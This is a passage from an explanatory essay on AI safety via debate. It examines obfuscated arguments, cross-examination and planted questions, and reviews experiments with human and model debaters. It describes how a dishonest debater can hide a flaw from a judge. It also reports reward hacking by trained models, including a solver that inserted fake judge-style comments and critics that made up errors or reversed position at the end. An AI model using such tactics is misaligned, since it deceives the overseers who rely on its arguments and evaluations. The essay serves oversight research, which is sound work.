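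How long this will last is somewhat uncertain. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the systems affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, had read the US government's advice on the same discoveries as a warning about 256-bit elliptic curves, a different kind of cryptography from RSA, and noted that the advice did not single out RSA.

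Whether an argument is obfuscated depends on what the debaters know. In early September 2026, a liar could have used the same argument to defend the claim that RSA-896 was prime, and an honest debater who couldn't factor it would have had to guess. Now that Weis has published the factors, the honest debater knows where the flaw is and can pick the right range every time, even though cross-examination hasn't improved.

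### The missing witness

Factoring is one case of a more general problem that Barnes and colleagues described in February. The debaters disagree about whether any string of 0s and 1s has a certain property. The honest debater has a good argument that such a string, called a witness, exists, but can't produce one. The liar says there is no witness, and supports this by dividing the strings into two groups and denying that either group contains one.

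A person can know that something exists without knowing what it is. There are only 366 possible birthdays, so at least two people in a group of 367 share one, but this doesn't tell anyone which two. A liar who claims that no two people share a birthday can divide the 67,161 possible pairs into halves, then quarters, and so on. If only one pair matches and the honest debater has no time to ask for birthdays, it will find that pair by guessing about once in 67,000 debates.

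If only one string of length 30 is a witness, the chance is about one in a billion per debate, and each extra digit halves it.

### Many small errors

A liar can also get away with an argument that contains several errors. In another example from Barnes and colleagues, the debaters must count how many numbers in a large range have some property. They can count exactly in small ranges, but for larger ones they usually have to rely on an estimate, which is sometimes a little too high or too low. They happen to know the exact total for the range under debate.

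Suppose the true total is 1,000,000 and the liar claims 1,000,008. To support this, the liar has to give a count for each half of the range.

| | First half | Second half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True count | 500,210 | 499,790 | 1,000,000 |
| Estimate available to both debaters | 500,212 | 499,788 | 1,000,000 |
| Liar's claim | 500,216 | 499,792 | 1,000,008 |
| Liar's claim minus the estimate | 4 | 4 | 8 |
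| Liar's actual error | 6 | 2 | 8 |

The liar sees that the estimates for the two halves add up to 8 less than the total it needs, so it adds 4 to each. The first half now contains more of the error than the second, but the honest debater has only the same estimates, and by those, both halves are 4 too high. It therefore picks one at random, and the liar divides that half in the same way.

Each choice narrows the range under debate and, on average, excludes half the remaining errors. The expected number of errors in the range falls from 8 to 1 after three choices, and to 8/1,024, or less than 0.01, after ten. When the range is small enough to count exactly, the liar's claim about it is probably true.

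If the number of blind choices is much larger than log<sub>2</sub>(errors), the honest debater will probably miss every error. The logarithm is the number of times you can halve the errors before only one is left, which is 3 for 8 errors. The number of errors therefore has to grow exponentially with the depth of the tree for the honest debater to have a reasonable chance of finding one. After 20 blind choices, it would take about a million errors to leave one, on average, in the branch that the judge sees.

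The rule works only if the estimate is fairly accurate and the honest debater is choosing blindly. If the estimate were poor, the liar would put large mistakes of its own into the two halves, too high in one and too low in the other, and there would be more errors to find. The choices were not blind in the debate about primes up to 20. The honest debater could count every range itself, so it followed the one extra prime all the way down.

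### Who knows where the flaw is

Sometimes the liar knows where the flaw is and the honest debater doesn't. For example, the liar might secretly choose two large primes, multiply them and claim that the product is prime. It then knows which range contains the smaller factor. Cross-examination doesn't force it to reveal this, because it can consistently deny that there is a factor in that range, just as it does for every other range. The honest debater benefits only if the liar slips, perhaps by refusing to answer about one range or by giving different answers about it. This case doesn't arise if each debater knows what the other knows, as Barnes and colleagues assumed.

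| Who can locate the flaw | Example | What cross-examination achieves | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both debaters | The iceberg argument, or the claim that there are 9 primes up to 20 | The honest debater should win | The liar has to settle what each claim means, and the honest debater then knows which claim is false |
| Only the dishonest debater | A liar multiplies two secret primes and claims that the product is prime | It helps if the liar slips | A liar who always denies the flaw stays consistent, but evasive or varying answers about one step can give it away |
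| Neither debater | The argument with 1,024 leaves, or the claim that RSA-2048 is prime | It stops the liar from changing the argument, but the honest debater still has to guess where to attack | The liar's answers would be the same wherever the flaw was |

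## Can a judge tell an honest long argument from an obfuscated one?

Barnes and Christiano looked for a way to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones and couldn't find one, because true conclusions sometimes need arguments that look the same. If a judge could tell them apart, the only other rule debate would need is that a debater who uses an obfuscated argument loses. That rule would catch the liars whom cross-examination misses because they don't change their story.

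### What the judge sees

Suppose a debater defends the claim that a new bridge design is safe with an argument whose 1,024 steps must all be right. The critic replies that the argument contains a mistake but that it can't find the mistake. The critic is lying if the design is safe, and may be telling the truth if it isn't.

| | Sound argument | Obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| What both debaters know | The design is safe | The design is unsafe |
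| False steps | None | One, and neither debater knows which |
| What the defender says | An error is unlikely enough to trust the argument | The same |
| What the critic says | An error is too likely to trust the argument | The same |
| Who is honest | The defender | The critic |
| Chance that ten random checks find nothing wrong | 100% | About 99% |

The judge sees only the argument, what the two debaters say about it, and the results of any checks.

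A critic who invents a specific error is easier for a judge to handle than one who claims there is a mistake somewhere without identifying a step, because the judge can look at the step in question. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) includes instructions for a dishonest debater to make up a plausible-sounding error of this specific kind when the solution under review is correct.

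The judge could adopt a default, but a liar can exploit either one. If the defender wins whenever nobody has shown a flaw, liars can win with obfuscated arguments. If the critic wins by default, a liar can defeat any long true argument by saying that it contains a mistake. Barnes pointed out in 2025 that a judge can instead ignore every argument that might be obfuscated. This preserves soundness but gives up completeness, because an honest defender also loses if the only argument available is a long one. Barnes had always thought of obfuscation as a completeness problem.

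Li and colleagues proved a limit on how well any judge can do, even one that sees the whole argument tree, has an honest critic as an assistant, and may talk to the defender as much as it likes. If the judge and critic can check *m* leaves between them, there is always some false version of the bridge argument that the judge accepts with a probability within *m*/1,024 of that for the true version. For ten checks, that difference is less than one percentage point. To be right at least 95% of the time on both the true and the false version, the judge and critic would have to check at least 922 of the 1,024 leaves.

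The theorem assumes that the defender follows the same strategy in both cases. A liar could do this if they didn't know where the flaw was. The theorem also assumes that the judge and the critic can learn whether a leaf is true only by checking it. To do better, they need another kind of evidence, such as which mistakes the debaters can find.

### Possible signs of obfuscation

A liar makes up an obfuscated argument to fit a conclusion, so it isn't the reason anyone came to believe that conclusion. But an honest argument often isn't the reason for the belief either. An experienced doctor might recognise a rash at a glance, but to convince a layperson she has to describe its colour and edges and rule out other causes one by one, none of which she did when she made the diagnosis.

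Barnes and Christiano think that experts can often justifiably be 90% confident in a claim even when they couldn't, in a reasonable time, write out an argument for it that a layperson could check. The experts' concepts are more sophisticated than the judge's, and they may trust those concepts because of experience. So even if the judge could read a debater's activations and see that its argument didn't match its reasoning, this wouldn't show that the argument was dishonest.

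Obfuscated arguments are long and conjunctive, meaning that one false step is enough to ruin them. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of some honest physics arguments and found that these can also be long and fairly conjunctive, with around 30 claims when less than half the tree was expanded. Their honest argument about a puzzle called "Three bergs" had more than 20 claims when they had reached the bottom of only one branch. They hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotes could support one of those claims, so they thought the honest debater would probably lose if the judge ruled on it.

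The judge also has to be very confident about each step. The largest disagreement at any leaf in the honest physics arguments was between about 100% and 96%. Barnes and Christiano found that the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater, which they thought was probably unreasonable. Even that may not be enough, because a judge who is 99% sure of each of 30 claims, with independent chances of error, should be only 74% sure that all 30 are true. For 100 claims, this falls to 37%.

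A commenter on the December writeup also noticed that, in a puzzle about a ball attached to a pole, the honest debater spread its doubt equally over every part of the argument. Those are the probabilities you would give if you knew only that the conclusion was false. This could be a sign that the critic doesn't know where the flaw is, but a dishonest critic can spread its doubt just as evenly over a sound argument.

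The December rules also require a debater who wants to choose the next branch to give up a small part of its score, as a kind of bet. As Barnes explained to Filan, a debater who knows where the mistake is can do this several times, because it will win the points back when it reaches the mistake. A debater attacking a sound argument never finds a mistake, so it loses the points it bet. The bet therefore helps the judge recognise critics who can locate a flaw. It doesn't separate an honest critic who can't find a real flaw from a dishonest critic who has made one up, because both should expect to lose points by betting.

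### Would anyone have found a flaw?

Not finding a mistake in an argument is sometimes good evidence that there isn't one. Barnes and Christiano therefore limit their claim that judges can't tell an honest long argument from an obfuscated one. The claim applies only if the honest debater can't convince the judge that the opponent would have shown a flaw if there were one. The debater might be unable to do this because the opponent wouldn't have found a flaw, because the debater doesn't know whether the opponent would have, or because the debater knows but can't explain why to the judge.

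Suppose a judge sees 2,000 arguments and half of them contain a flaw. If critics find 90% of the flaws, the arguments in which they found no flaw include 100 flawed ones and 1,000 sound ones, so each has about a 9% chance of being flawed. If critics find only 0.1% of the flaws, 999 flawed arguments and 1,000 sound ones remain, and the chance is still almost 50%.

In general, if *p* is the probability of a flaw before the debate and *d* is the chance that the critic would show it (the detection rate), the probability of a flaw after the critic fails to show one is

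*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

With *p* = 50%, this gives:

| Detection rate | Probability of a flaw when nobody has shown one |
|---|---|
| 99% | 1% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 50% |

An honest debater that guesses its way down a tree with 1,024 leaves finds the flaw about 0.1% of the time. At that rate, about 2,300 independent debates would have to end with no flaw found before the probability of a flaw fell to 9%.

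The judge therefore has to know the detection rate at least roughly. If the judge thinks detection rates of 90% and 0.1% are equally likely, a debate in which nobody shows a flaw lowers the probability that the argument has one only to about 35%. A liar only needs the judge to be unsure whether flaws are easy to find.

In the factoring example, Barnes and Christiano think the honest debater might settle this by convincing the judge that a mistake in the proof behind the primality test would be much easier to find than the factors. The judge could then trust the proof because nobody has found a mistake in it, without also believing that the number has no factors.

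It is harder for a judge to tell an honest argument from an obfuscated one when both are long and look alike. Barnes and Christiano point out that mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years. For example, Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and Percy Heawood published a paper showing the mistake in it 11 years later.

Researchers could try to measure the detection rate by showing flawed arguments to other experts. A commenter asked in 2020 whether anyone had done this with the physics arguments, and Barnes replied that they had not done so systematically. Even a careful measurement could mislead the judge, because a liar can choose an argument whose flaw is especially hard to find. Debaters who find 90% of accidental mistakes might find almost none of the flaws a liar chooses.

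### Suspicion based on experience

The same commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The December rules already included something similar, an extra question in each round about which answer is better, given everything the debaters have claimed in that round. Barnes and Christiano added it to handle claims that are true individually but misleading together.

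Barnes agreed that a debate about the argument as a whole was the obvious next step, but she worried that the honest debater may have good reasons for suspicion and be unable to justify them to the judge. For example, it may have learned from working through many physics problems that one approach tends to make things messy while another keeps them simple. The dishonest debater succeeds if the argument looks fine to the judge, even if every expert would find it suspicious.

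In her interview with Filan, Barnes gave the example of a mechanics problem that someone could solve using either energy or forces. She might find the argument from forces a bit fishy, because arguments from energy are generally simpler. But if the debate were about quantum physics, she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like, and judges will often be in that position.

Suppose the honest debater says that, in its experience, energy works better for problems like this one, and the liar says that forces work better. The honest debater could try to support its claim by stating how well each method did on each half of the examples it has seen. The liar could then dispute one of those figures, and they could keep dividing the examples until the judge could check one. But a model that has learned a rule of thumb usually doesn't retain how it performed on each training example.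 Neither debater would know which half to dispute, so the debate about the argument would have the same problem as the argument itself.

### Testing a debater with planted questions

In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a June 2024 post, Brown-Cohen and Irving proposed a way to test a debater's abilities directly. They start from the fact that a liar may also be lying about what it knows. In the factoring example, the liar says that a range contains no factor when the truthful answer would be "I don't know". The honest debater might be able to expose this lie without finding the flaw in the argument.

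The honest debater can test the liar by multiplying two large primes and asking a fresh copy of the liar whether the product has a factor in a particular range. The honest debater knows the answer because it chose the primes. If the copy says no for every range, as the liar did in the debate, the honest debater can pick the range that contains a factor and show the judge that factor.

Brown-Cohen and Irving call these trapdoor questions, because the questioner has a secret way to answer them. The debate would go as follows.

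1. The defender writes out its argument, including its answers to all the subquestions.
2. The critic either challenges one of these steps or makes up a similar subquestion whose answer it secretly knows.
3. If the critic makes up a question, it puts the question to a fresh copy of the defender that hasn't seen the debate.
4. If the copy gives a definite answer, the critic may make that answer the subject of the next round. It should do this when the answer is wrong, because it can prove the right one.
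5. If the copy says "I don't know", the critic has to return to the original argument and challenge one of its steps.
6. The debate continues in this way until it reaches a step that the judge can decide.

A planted question tests whether a debater can do what it claims, whereas cross-examination tests whether its answers are consistent. Planted questions work only if the critic can make up questions with known answers and the defender can't tell them apart from questions that come up in real debates.

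For some problems, the critic can't make up suitable questions. Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input into a fixed-length string of bits. The debater receives a random string *x* and has to find a string *w* so that hashing *x* and *w* together gives a fixed result, such as all zeros. If the result is 256 bits long, a guess succeeds about once in 10<sup>77</sup> tries. The critic can't plant a solution, because finding any pair that works is as hard for the critic as for everyone else.

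Planting a solution is easy in a slightly different problem, where the debater receives both *x* and a target *y* and has to find a *w* that produces *y*. The critic can choose *x* and *w* at random, compute *y* and keep *w* secret. Without *w*, nobody can feasibly distinguish this *x* and *y* from a random pair. The critic can do this because it chooses the target after the solution.

The critic has similar freedom in *k*-SAT, a family of logic puzzles in which the solver sets variables to true or false to satisfy a list of short conditions. The critic can first choose, or "plant", a solution and then write conditions that fit it. But it has to choose the conditions carefully. *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* (2026) explains that if they are a random selection of those that fit the planted solution, a solver can find a solution in linear time. A copy of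 the liar could then pass the test without being able to answer the real questions. Mathematicians have found "quiet" ways to plant solutions so that the puzzles behave much more like random ones, at least in certain ranges.

Brown-Cohen and Irving also considered limiting debate to subjects in which each type of question comes up roughly as often as its opposite. The critic could then choose a question and a possible solution at random. If the solution worked, the critic would ask that question. If not, the critic would ask the opposite question, which the solution would answer. But the opposite of an easy question can be very hard. A computer can quickly check whether a network contains a route of at most *k* steps between two points. Checking whether it contains a route of more than *k* steps that never visits the same point twice is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every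 case. An honest debater with limited computation might fail a test that includes such questions.

A commenter on the post raised the more basic objection that the copy could just answer "I don't know". Under the rules above, the critic would then have to return to the original argument and guess where the flaw was. The liar could explain that it knows the factors of the original number but not of this new one. Sometimes that would be true, since people who have read Weis's result know the factors of RSA-896, but most of them couldn't factor a new number of the same size.

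Irving replied that the critic would need some reason to think the planted questions were about as difficult as the original ones. If the copy kept answering "I don't know" to questions of similar difficulty, that would be evidence that the defender couldn't answer the original questions either. But he and Brown-Cohen didn't know a useful way to state that assumption precisely, so they couldn't make the protocol work. He added that they had found a different protocol with better properties, probably prover-estimator debate, which they published a year later.

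Another suggestion, from the discussion under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, applies to cases less extreme than factoring. Often a debater gives the best answer it has found so far, though more work might turn up a better one. The judge could then test whether the result depends on which side gets more computation. If critics with more computation keep finding flaws, the judge learns something about the detection rate. This test is much less useful for factoring, because a debater can do a huge amount of extra work and have nothing to show the judge until it finds a factor.

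### Barnes's two hopes

In 2025, Barnes divided the remaining hopes about obfuscated arguments into two groups. One is that researchers can design a protocol that distinguishes honest long arguments from obfuscated ones. It would have to recognise when a debate follows the structure of the debaters' own understanding, so that they could easily tell which branch contained a flaw if there was one. She thinks the proof behind a primality test differs from the search for factors in this way, as well as in length. The debaters have mathematical concepts that let them quickly judge whether a step in the proof is correct, but no concept that shows them which range contains a factor.

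A protocol like this would let judges trust some long arguments that a single mistake would invalidate. The planted questions of 2024 might have served this purpose, since they test whether a debater can answer the kind of question its argument depends on. Such a protocol wouldn't help with answers that a model gets right but can't support with any argument people understand.

The other hope is that obfuscated arguments rarely cause trouble in practice. Barnes thought it plausible that her recipe for constructing them doesn't work for every claim, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured. When debaters know something, they may also usually be able to find an honest argument for it that is short enough and doesn't depend on every step being right. She thought exceptions were easy to find, such as a model that has learned to translate between two languages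 without ever seeing a translation, but that they might be fairly rare. The honest debaters in her experiments may also have used the wrong tactics, and might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence.

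## How often the problem appears in human and AI debates

Nobody has measured how often obfuscated arguments would decide real debates. Barnes and Christiano encountered obfuscated arguments when people debated physics puzzles, and thought they could build one for each of the puzzles. Later experiments have not found them to be a serious obstacle, but most used short arguments, or mistakes that a debater could find by redoing the work, so the problem had little chance to appear.

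### The physics debates

In the second half of 2019, Barnes and colleagues ran debates on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require careful understanding but little calculation. An honest debater and a dishonest one, who both knew the subject well, argued for different answers. A judge with no special knowledge of physics had at most ten minutes to read the debate. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time.

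The researchers first planned a more conventional experiment, comparing judges who read a debate with judges who saw no debate, or only a single explanation of a right or wrong answer. Debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters, and workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged the transcripts. The researchers worried that these workers were rushing, so they switched to smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour and could question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably. If debate works as intended, honesty should have a large and systematic advantage, so the researchers stopped looking for small improvements over a baseline and set the 90% target instead.

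From then on, they repeatedly ran debates, looked for a trick that let the dishonest debater win, and changed the rules to stop it. By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had a fix for every major trick except one.

| How a dishonest debater could win or stall | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Dodging questions and steering away from weak points | Explicit rounds, each about one disputed claim |
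| Using one phrase in two senses | Cross-examination |
| Making true claims that mislead when put together | An extra question about which answer the claims support |
| Returning to the same question so that the debate never ends | A small charge for choosing the next branch |
| Overstating how certain a claim is | Scores for accurate probabilities instead of a simple win or loss |
| Making an obfuscated argument | None found |

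Training debaters only to win would teach them to exaggerate, and the change to the scoring deals with this problem. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest debater says 99.99%. The dishonest debater's answer looks better whenever the claim turns out to be true, which is 98% of the time.

We can't infer from these debates how common obfuscation is across ordinary questions, because Barnes and colleagues chose their questions to expose weaknesses, looking for "the easiest thing that should work but doesn't". They also left out some questions that might have been even harder for debate. For example, they dropped one about the odd behaviour of slinkies because videos showed the answer but none of the debaters could explain it.

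### The Bernoulli case

An early example of the problem came up when Barnes argued both sides of a debate about whether water would squirt further from one of two pipes. She believed that, without friction, it had to squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. Any correct argument for a difference would have to involve friction or some other loss of energy.

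As the dishonest debater, she could argue as follows:

1. According to the Bernoulli principle, fluid at a given height has lower pressure where it flows faster.
2. The principle applies when the fluid loses no energy.
3. Higher pressure makes water squirt further.
4. The principle suggests that the pressure is higher in one of the pipes.
5. Water from that pipe therefore squirts further.

The honest debater was fairly sure that this was wrong, but she couldn't say which step was at fault. Cross-examination could not have helped, since both debaters knew exactly the same things and the argument didn't change.

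A judge might still have sided with the honest debater because the point about perpetual motion is simpler. Barnes and colleagues didn't want to rely on that. They wanted the judge to decide one very small claim, which seems more likely to work in unfamiliar subjects than comparing two large arguments.

The case is evidence that the problem can arise without anyone knowing how to produce it deliberately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite the human experiments as a sign that obfuscation is "a likely attractor state in some settings", meaning that debaters may drift towards it. But this was one debate, and the argument had only a few steps. Barnes didn't know enough about fluid mechanics to find the flaw, but a specialist might well have found it quickly. A very long argument could hide a flaw from specialists too.

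### The argument trees

The trees Barnes and Christiano published in December 2020 are closer to the long arguments that worry them. They drew dishonest trees for three puzzles, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each node is a question with an honest answer and a dishonest one. The dishonest answers to the questions below a node are supposed to imply the node's own dishonest answer. In one tree, two "yes" answers are supposed to imply that something speeds up.

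Such a tree can go wrong in two ways: a node may not follow from the nodes below it, or a dishonest answer may be obviously worse than the honest one. Barnes and Christiano found no easier way to locate the flaw than to look at every node. At each early split, they couldn't tell which half contained it.

The scoring rule helps explain why, in the honest trees of around 30 nodes, a judge often needed 99% confidence to favour the honest debater when the widest gap at a leaf was about 100% against 96%. Suppose the honest debater gives a claim 99.9% and the dishonest debater gives it 96%, and that the rule compares the logarithms of these probabilities. If the claim is true, the honest debater gains

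ln(0.999 / 0.96) ≈ 0.04.

If it is false, the honest debater loses

ln(0.04 / 0.001) ≈ 3.7.

A judge who gives the claim probability *p* therefore favours the honest debater only if 0.04*p* is greater than 3.7(1 − *p*), which requires *p* to be above about 98.9%. If the dishonest debater had said 98% instead of 96%, the judge would need to be about 99.4% sure.

Barnes and Christiano wrote that, as far as they could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments like these for all the physics questions they had been studying. This is the strongest evidence that the problem is common, since the arguments are in ordinary language and don't depend on a special case like factoring. But they built the arguments themselves and did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws, so a physicist who has taught the subject for years may be able to find flaws that they could not.

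An experiment with people could also make the problem look rarer than it is. Barnes pointed out that AI models might be able to use obfuscated arguments even if people aren't naturally very good at it. People may also have little need for them until the rules block easier tricks. She and Christiano found examples in free-form debates, but it was less clear how much the tactic helped, because a dishonest debater could already be ambiguous, change the subject or deliberately misinterpret the other side.

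### Later debates with human judges

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports a much larger experiment on reading comprehension. Debaters argued about a science fiction story, and the judge could read only the passages they quoted. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates between people. They picked it 74% of the time when a single person, who might be arguing for the wrong answer, tried to persuade them.

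The researchers did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in this setting. The stories averaged about 28,000 characters, short enough for an honest debater to reread and look for a passage that contradicted the dishonest debater. Most mistakes had simpler causes. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to make good use of the evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument, though a debate could have several causes of error. Only 4% of the mistakes involved a debate that even attentive judges would find hard to follow.

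This is good evidence that obfuscation is uncommon when a short text settles the question, but it provides little evidence about subjects in which the reasoning itself is long. The researchers also acknowledged that their debaters might have missed a strong dishonest strategy.

Low accuracy doesn't prove obfuscation either. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, individual judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, far below the 90% target of the physics experiments. But the debates were about factual claims in unfamiliar areas of science and technology, and about half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Each AI debater had three turns of about 100 words. With so little text, prior beliefs and weak explanations more likely caused the errors than a flaw that nobody could locate.

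### AI debaters

Transcripts can show whether a judge went wrong because a flaw in an argument was hidden. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 12 debates about logic puzzles in which its strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly but the judge had failed to use the information, so these were failures of judging rather than obfuscation.

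More recent experiments put debaters under pressure to win, which matters because training might make a rare dishonest strategy common. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model to play both Alice, who solved a competition maths problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. A weaker model judged whether Alice's final answer was correct.

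When trained without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge, for example by adding comments made to look like the judge's. Her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With Bob, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%.

This is a real benefit, but it doesn't rule out obfuscation. Even at the peak, about a quarter of Alice's answers were wrong, and the researchers don't report how often Bob knew an answer was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. The tasks weren't well suited to revealing this, because Bob could work through the whole problem privately and compare results, and the debate never went down through a tree of subclaims.

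In a side experiment, the researchers used the true answers to train Bob in two ways. When they rewarded him for classifying Alice's solutions as right or wrong, he learned to do it accurately. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the right verdict, he improved only slowly. Obfuscation would produce this kind of gap between knowing that a solution is wrong and being able to show it, but so would a judge that is hard to persuade or noisy feedback, the explanations the researchers suggest. Asking Bob to name the faulty step and checking his answer would help distinguish these explanations.

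The word limit on Bob's critiques makes the result harder to interpret, because when he loses, he may have failed to find the mistake or lacked the space to explain it. Without a limit, he wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. The researchers therefore penalised critiques above a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. In their summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they say that this might stop Bob from making some substantive criticisms and cause the judge to miss subtle flaws.

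In July 2026, Wells and colleagues reported a similar experiment on an easier set of maths problems. Debate training again made the solutions more accurate, but the critic learned to attack correct solutions in strong language. In debates with two critiques, it first agreed with the solution, then condemned it in the last turn, when the other side could no longer reply. A rule against contradictions could penalise this change of position.

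Obfuscated arguments were unlikely to appear in the experiments reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The model could already solve most of the problems, and Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. The arguments were short, and a critic allowed to reason at greater length could probably have found most of the errors.

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment simulated debaters instead of training them, which took less compute. It used 28 questions about programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The simulated debaters then chose the option most likely to persuade the judge, a method known as best-of-N.

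Solutions chosen with the help of a critic were generally more accurate than those chosen by the judge's opinion alone. Using the most effective critiques instead of ordinary ones made no measurable difference. This could be because most flaws were easy to find, or because the search was too small to include a more devious way of arguing. If a model writes an obfuscated argument once in a thousand attempts, there is about a 5% chance that 50 solutions will contain one.

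Arcadia Alignment also didn't let the critic reason in private, because of the cost. The critic sometimes suggested several flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, which made the judge suspicious. A critic that can't think before it speaks may miss a flaw it would have found with more preparation, so its failures wouldn't be good evidence of obfuscation.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied judges without training any models. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic decided whether to agree with it, and a weaker model gave the verdict. They compared this with a version without a critic, using a score that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally. On code and logic, the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of five pairs of models and made no clear difference for the other two. Elasky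 and colleagues (2026) added maths in *When does debate help a weak judge?* and found improvements in five of eight cases.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement and little from further rebuttals, so the debates didn't test whether a critic can trace a flaw through several rounds. They also had no debater assigned to defend a wrong answer. The solutions contained ordinary mistakes, and the critic was free to agree. A commenter said this sounded less like adversarial debate than "a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with some extra help.

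Still, the study gives a reason to worry about flaws that critics miss. In one pair of Qwen models, the judge's recall (roughly, how often it gave the right verdict) was 88% when the critic was right but 47% when the critic was wrong. An obfuscated argument that fooled the critic might well fool a judge like this too. Elasky and colleagues say they did not test the full safety case for debate, which also depends on assumptions about obfuscated arguments.

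### The dispute over experimental design

In 2025, Irving said that the experiments since 2020 had been underpowered in various ways, meaning they would probably have missed the problem even if it existed. One reason is the number of debates. If obfuscated arguments decided 1% of debates, a sample of 154 would include no such debates about 21% of the time, and a sample of 28 would include none about 75% of the time.

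Running more debates only helps if the tasks allow obfuscated arguments. Even a million debates about facts that a debater can look up would reveal very little about arguments whose flaws nobody can find. Irving therefore wanted new datasets designed to test for the problem, as well as more experiments with people.

Barnes argued for well-trained, well-informed judges who engage deeply with each debate. She also wanted a high standard of success, such as getting the right answer with very high reliability, rather than a statistically significant gain over a baseline. To detect a small gain, researchers need many debates, so they can put few resources into each one, which keeps it shallow.

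An experiment needs roughly 250 debates in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 74% to 84%. Researchers who demand near-perfect results can learn something from just 20 careful debates, because a method that is right only 80% of the time has about a 1% chance of getting all 20 right. With so few debates, they also have time to study each failure.

Irving agreed, and said that this high standard had set Barnes's experiments apart from some of the later ones. Their case is convincing if the goal is to find out whether debate can be trusted. Large, cheap experiments are still useful for comparing versions of the rules, but a version can outperform the others and still fail against obfuscated arguments. Reliable verdicts on questions where false arguments happen to be easy to refute wouldn't show that debate can be trusted either.

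In the same discussion, another participant suggested asking whether a particular textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. Only the debaters would see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that was also correct, so checking the mathematics wouldn't be enough. The honest debater would have to explain why one proof is more natural than another. This would test whether debaters can find robust arguments for judgements that rest on experience.

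### How to measure it

A direct test has to record whether the debaters can find the flaw, as well as who wins. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) notes that most oversight experiments check whether the judge reaches the right verdict, but few check whether the judge has found the real problem. A judge might reject a wrong solution because of a made-up error, and judging this way may fail on harder questions.

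Recchia and colleagues collected long solutions in medicine, maths, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. Experts either confirmed that each solution was correct or marked the errors in it. Researchers can use these labels to check whether a critic attacks the real mistake. But the experts found these mistakes, and no debater had trained to hide them, so the datasets can't show how often a debater determined to hide a mistake would succeed.

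A test of obfuscation could add that pressure in the following way:

1. Researchers choose questions that the debaters answer reliably and the judges don't.
2. A dishonest debater defends a wrong answer with an argument tree of a fixed size, and earns a reward if a copy of itself can't find the flaw. An honest debater defends a right answer with a tree of the same size.
3. Before each debate, the opponent says how likely the conclusion is to be true and, at every split, which side is more likely to contain a flaw.
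4. Specialists with much more time check every node and mark the flaws.
5. The debaters hold the debate, with cross-examination, in front of trained judges.

An argument would count as obfuscated if the opponent was, say, at least 90% sure that the conclusion was false but couldn't pick the flawed branch more often than chance. Testing for this wouldn't take a huge number of debates. In a tree with 64 leaves and one flaw, a debater has to make six choices to reach the flaw. A debater who guesses each time would reach it in about 2 debates out of 100, while one who is right 90% of the time at each split would reach it in about 53.

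The honest trees would show how often judges reject sound arguments of the same length. Researchers could also run the test on accidental mistakes, such as those in FindTheFlaws, to see how much harder a flaw is to find when someone has chosen it to be hard to spot. Repeating the test with larger trees and longer training would show whether the problem grows as debaters improve.

Checking every node would take the most work. The specialists would at least know that the conclusion was false, so they would have a reason to keep looking when an argument seemed sound. Formal proofs would take much less work to check, because software can check each line, but the debaters would have to work without that software because they could use it to find the flaw immediately.

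## First remedy: accept only arguments that can be checked in full or by sampling

A judge who can't tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones can refuse to rely on either. Barnes and Christiano came to roughly this conclusion in December 2020. They thought a judge might be able to trust an argument only if checking random steps would probably expose it if it were wrong. The argument therefore has to be small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be correct unless it has many flaws.

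### How many checks a judge needs

Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps and the judge has time to check 100 of them, chosen at random. If a single wrong step invalidates the argument, the judge has a 100/1,024 chance of finding it, or about 10%. To have a 99% chance, the judge would have to check 1,014 of the 1,024 steps.

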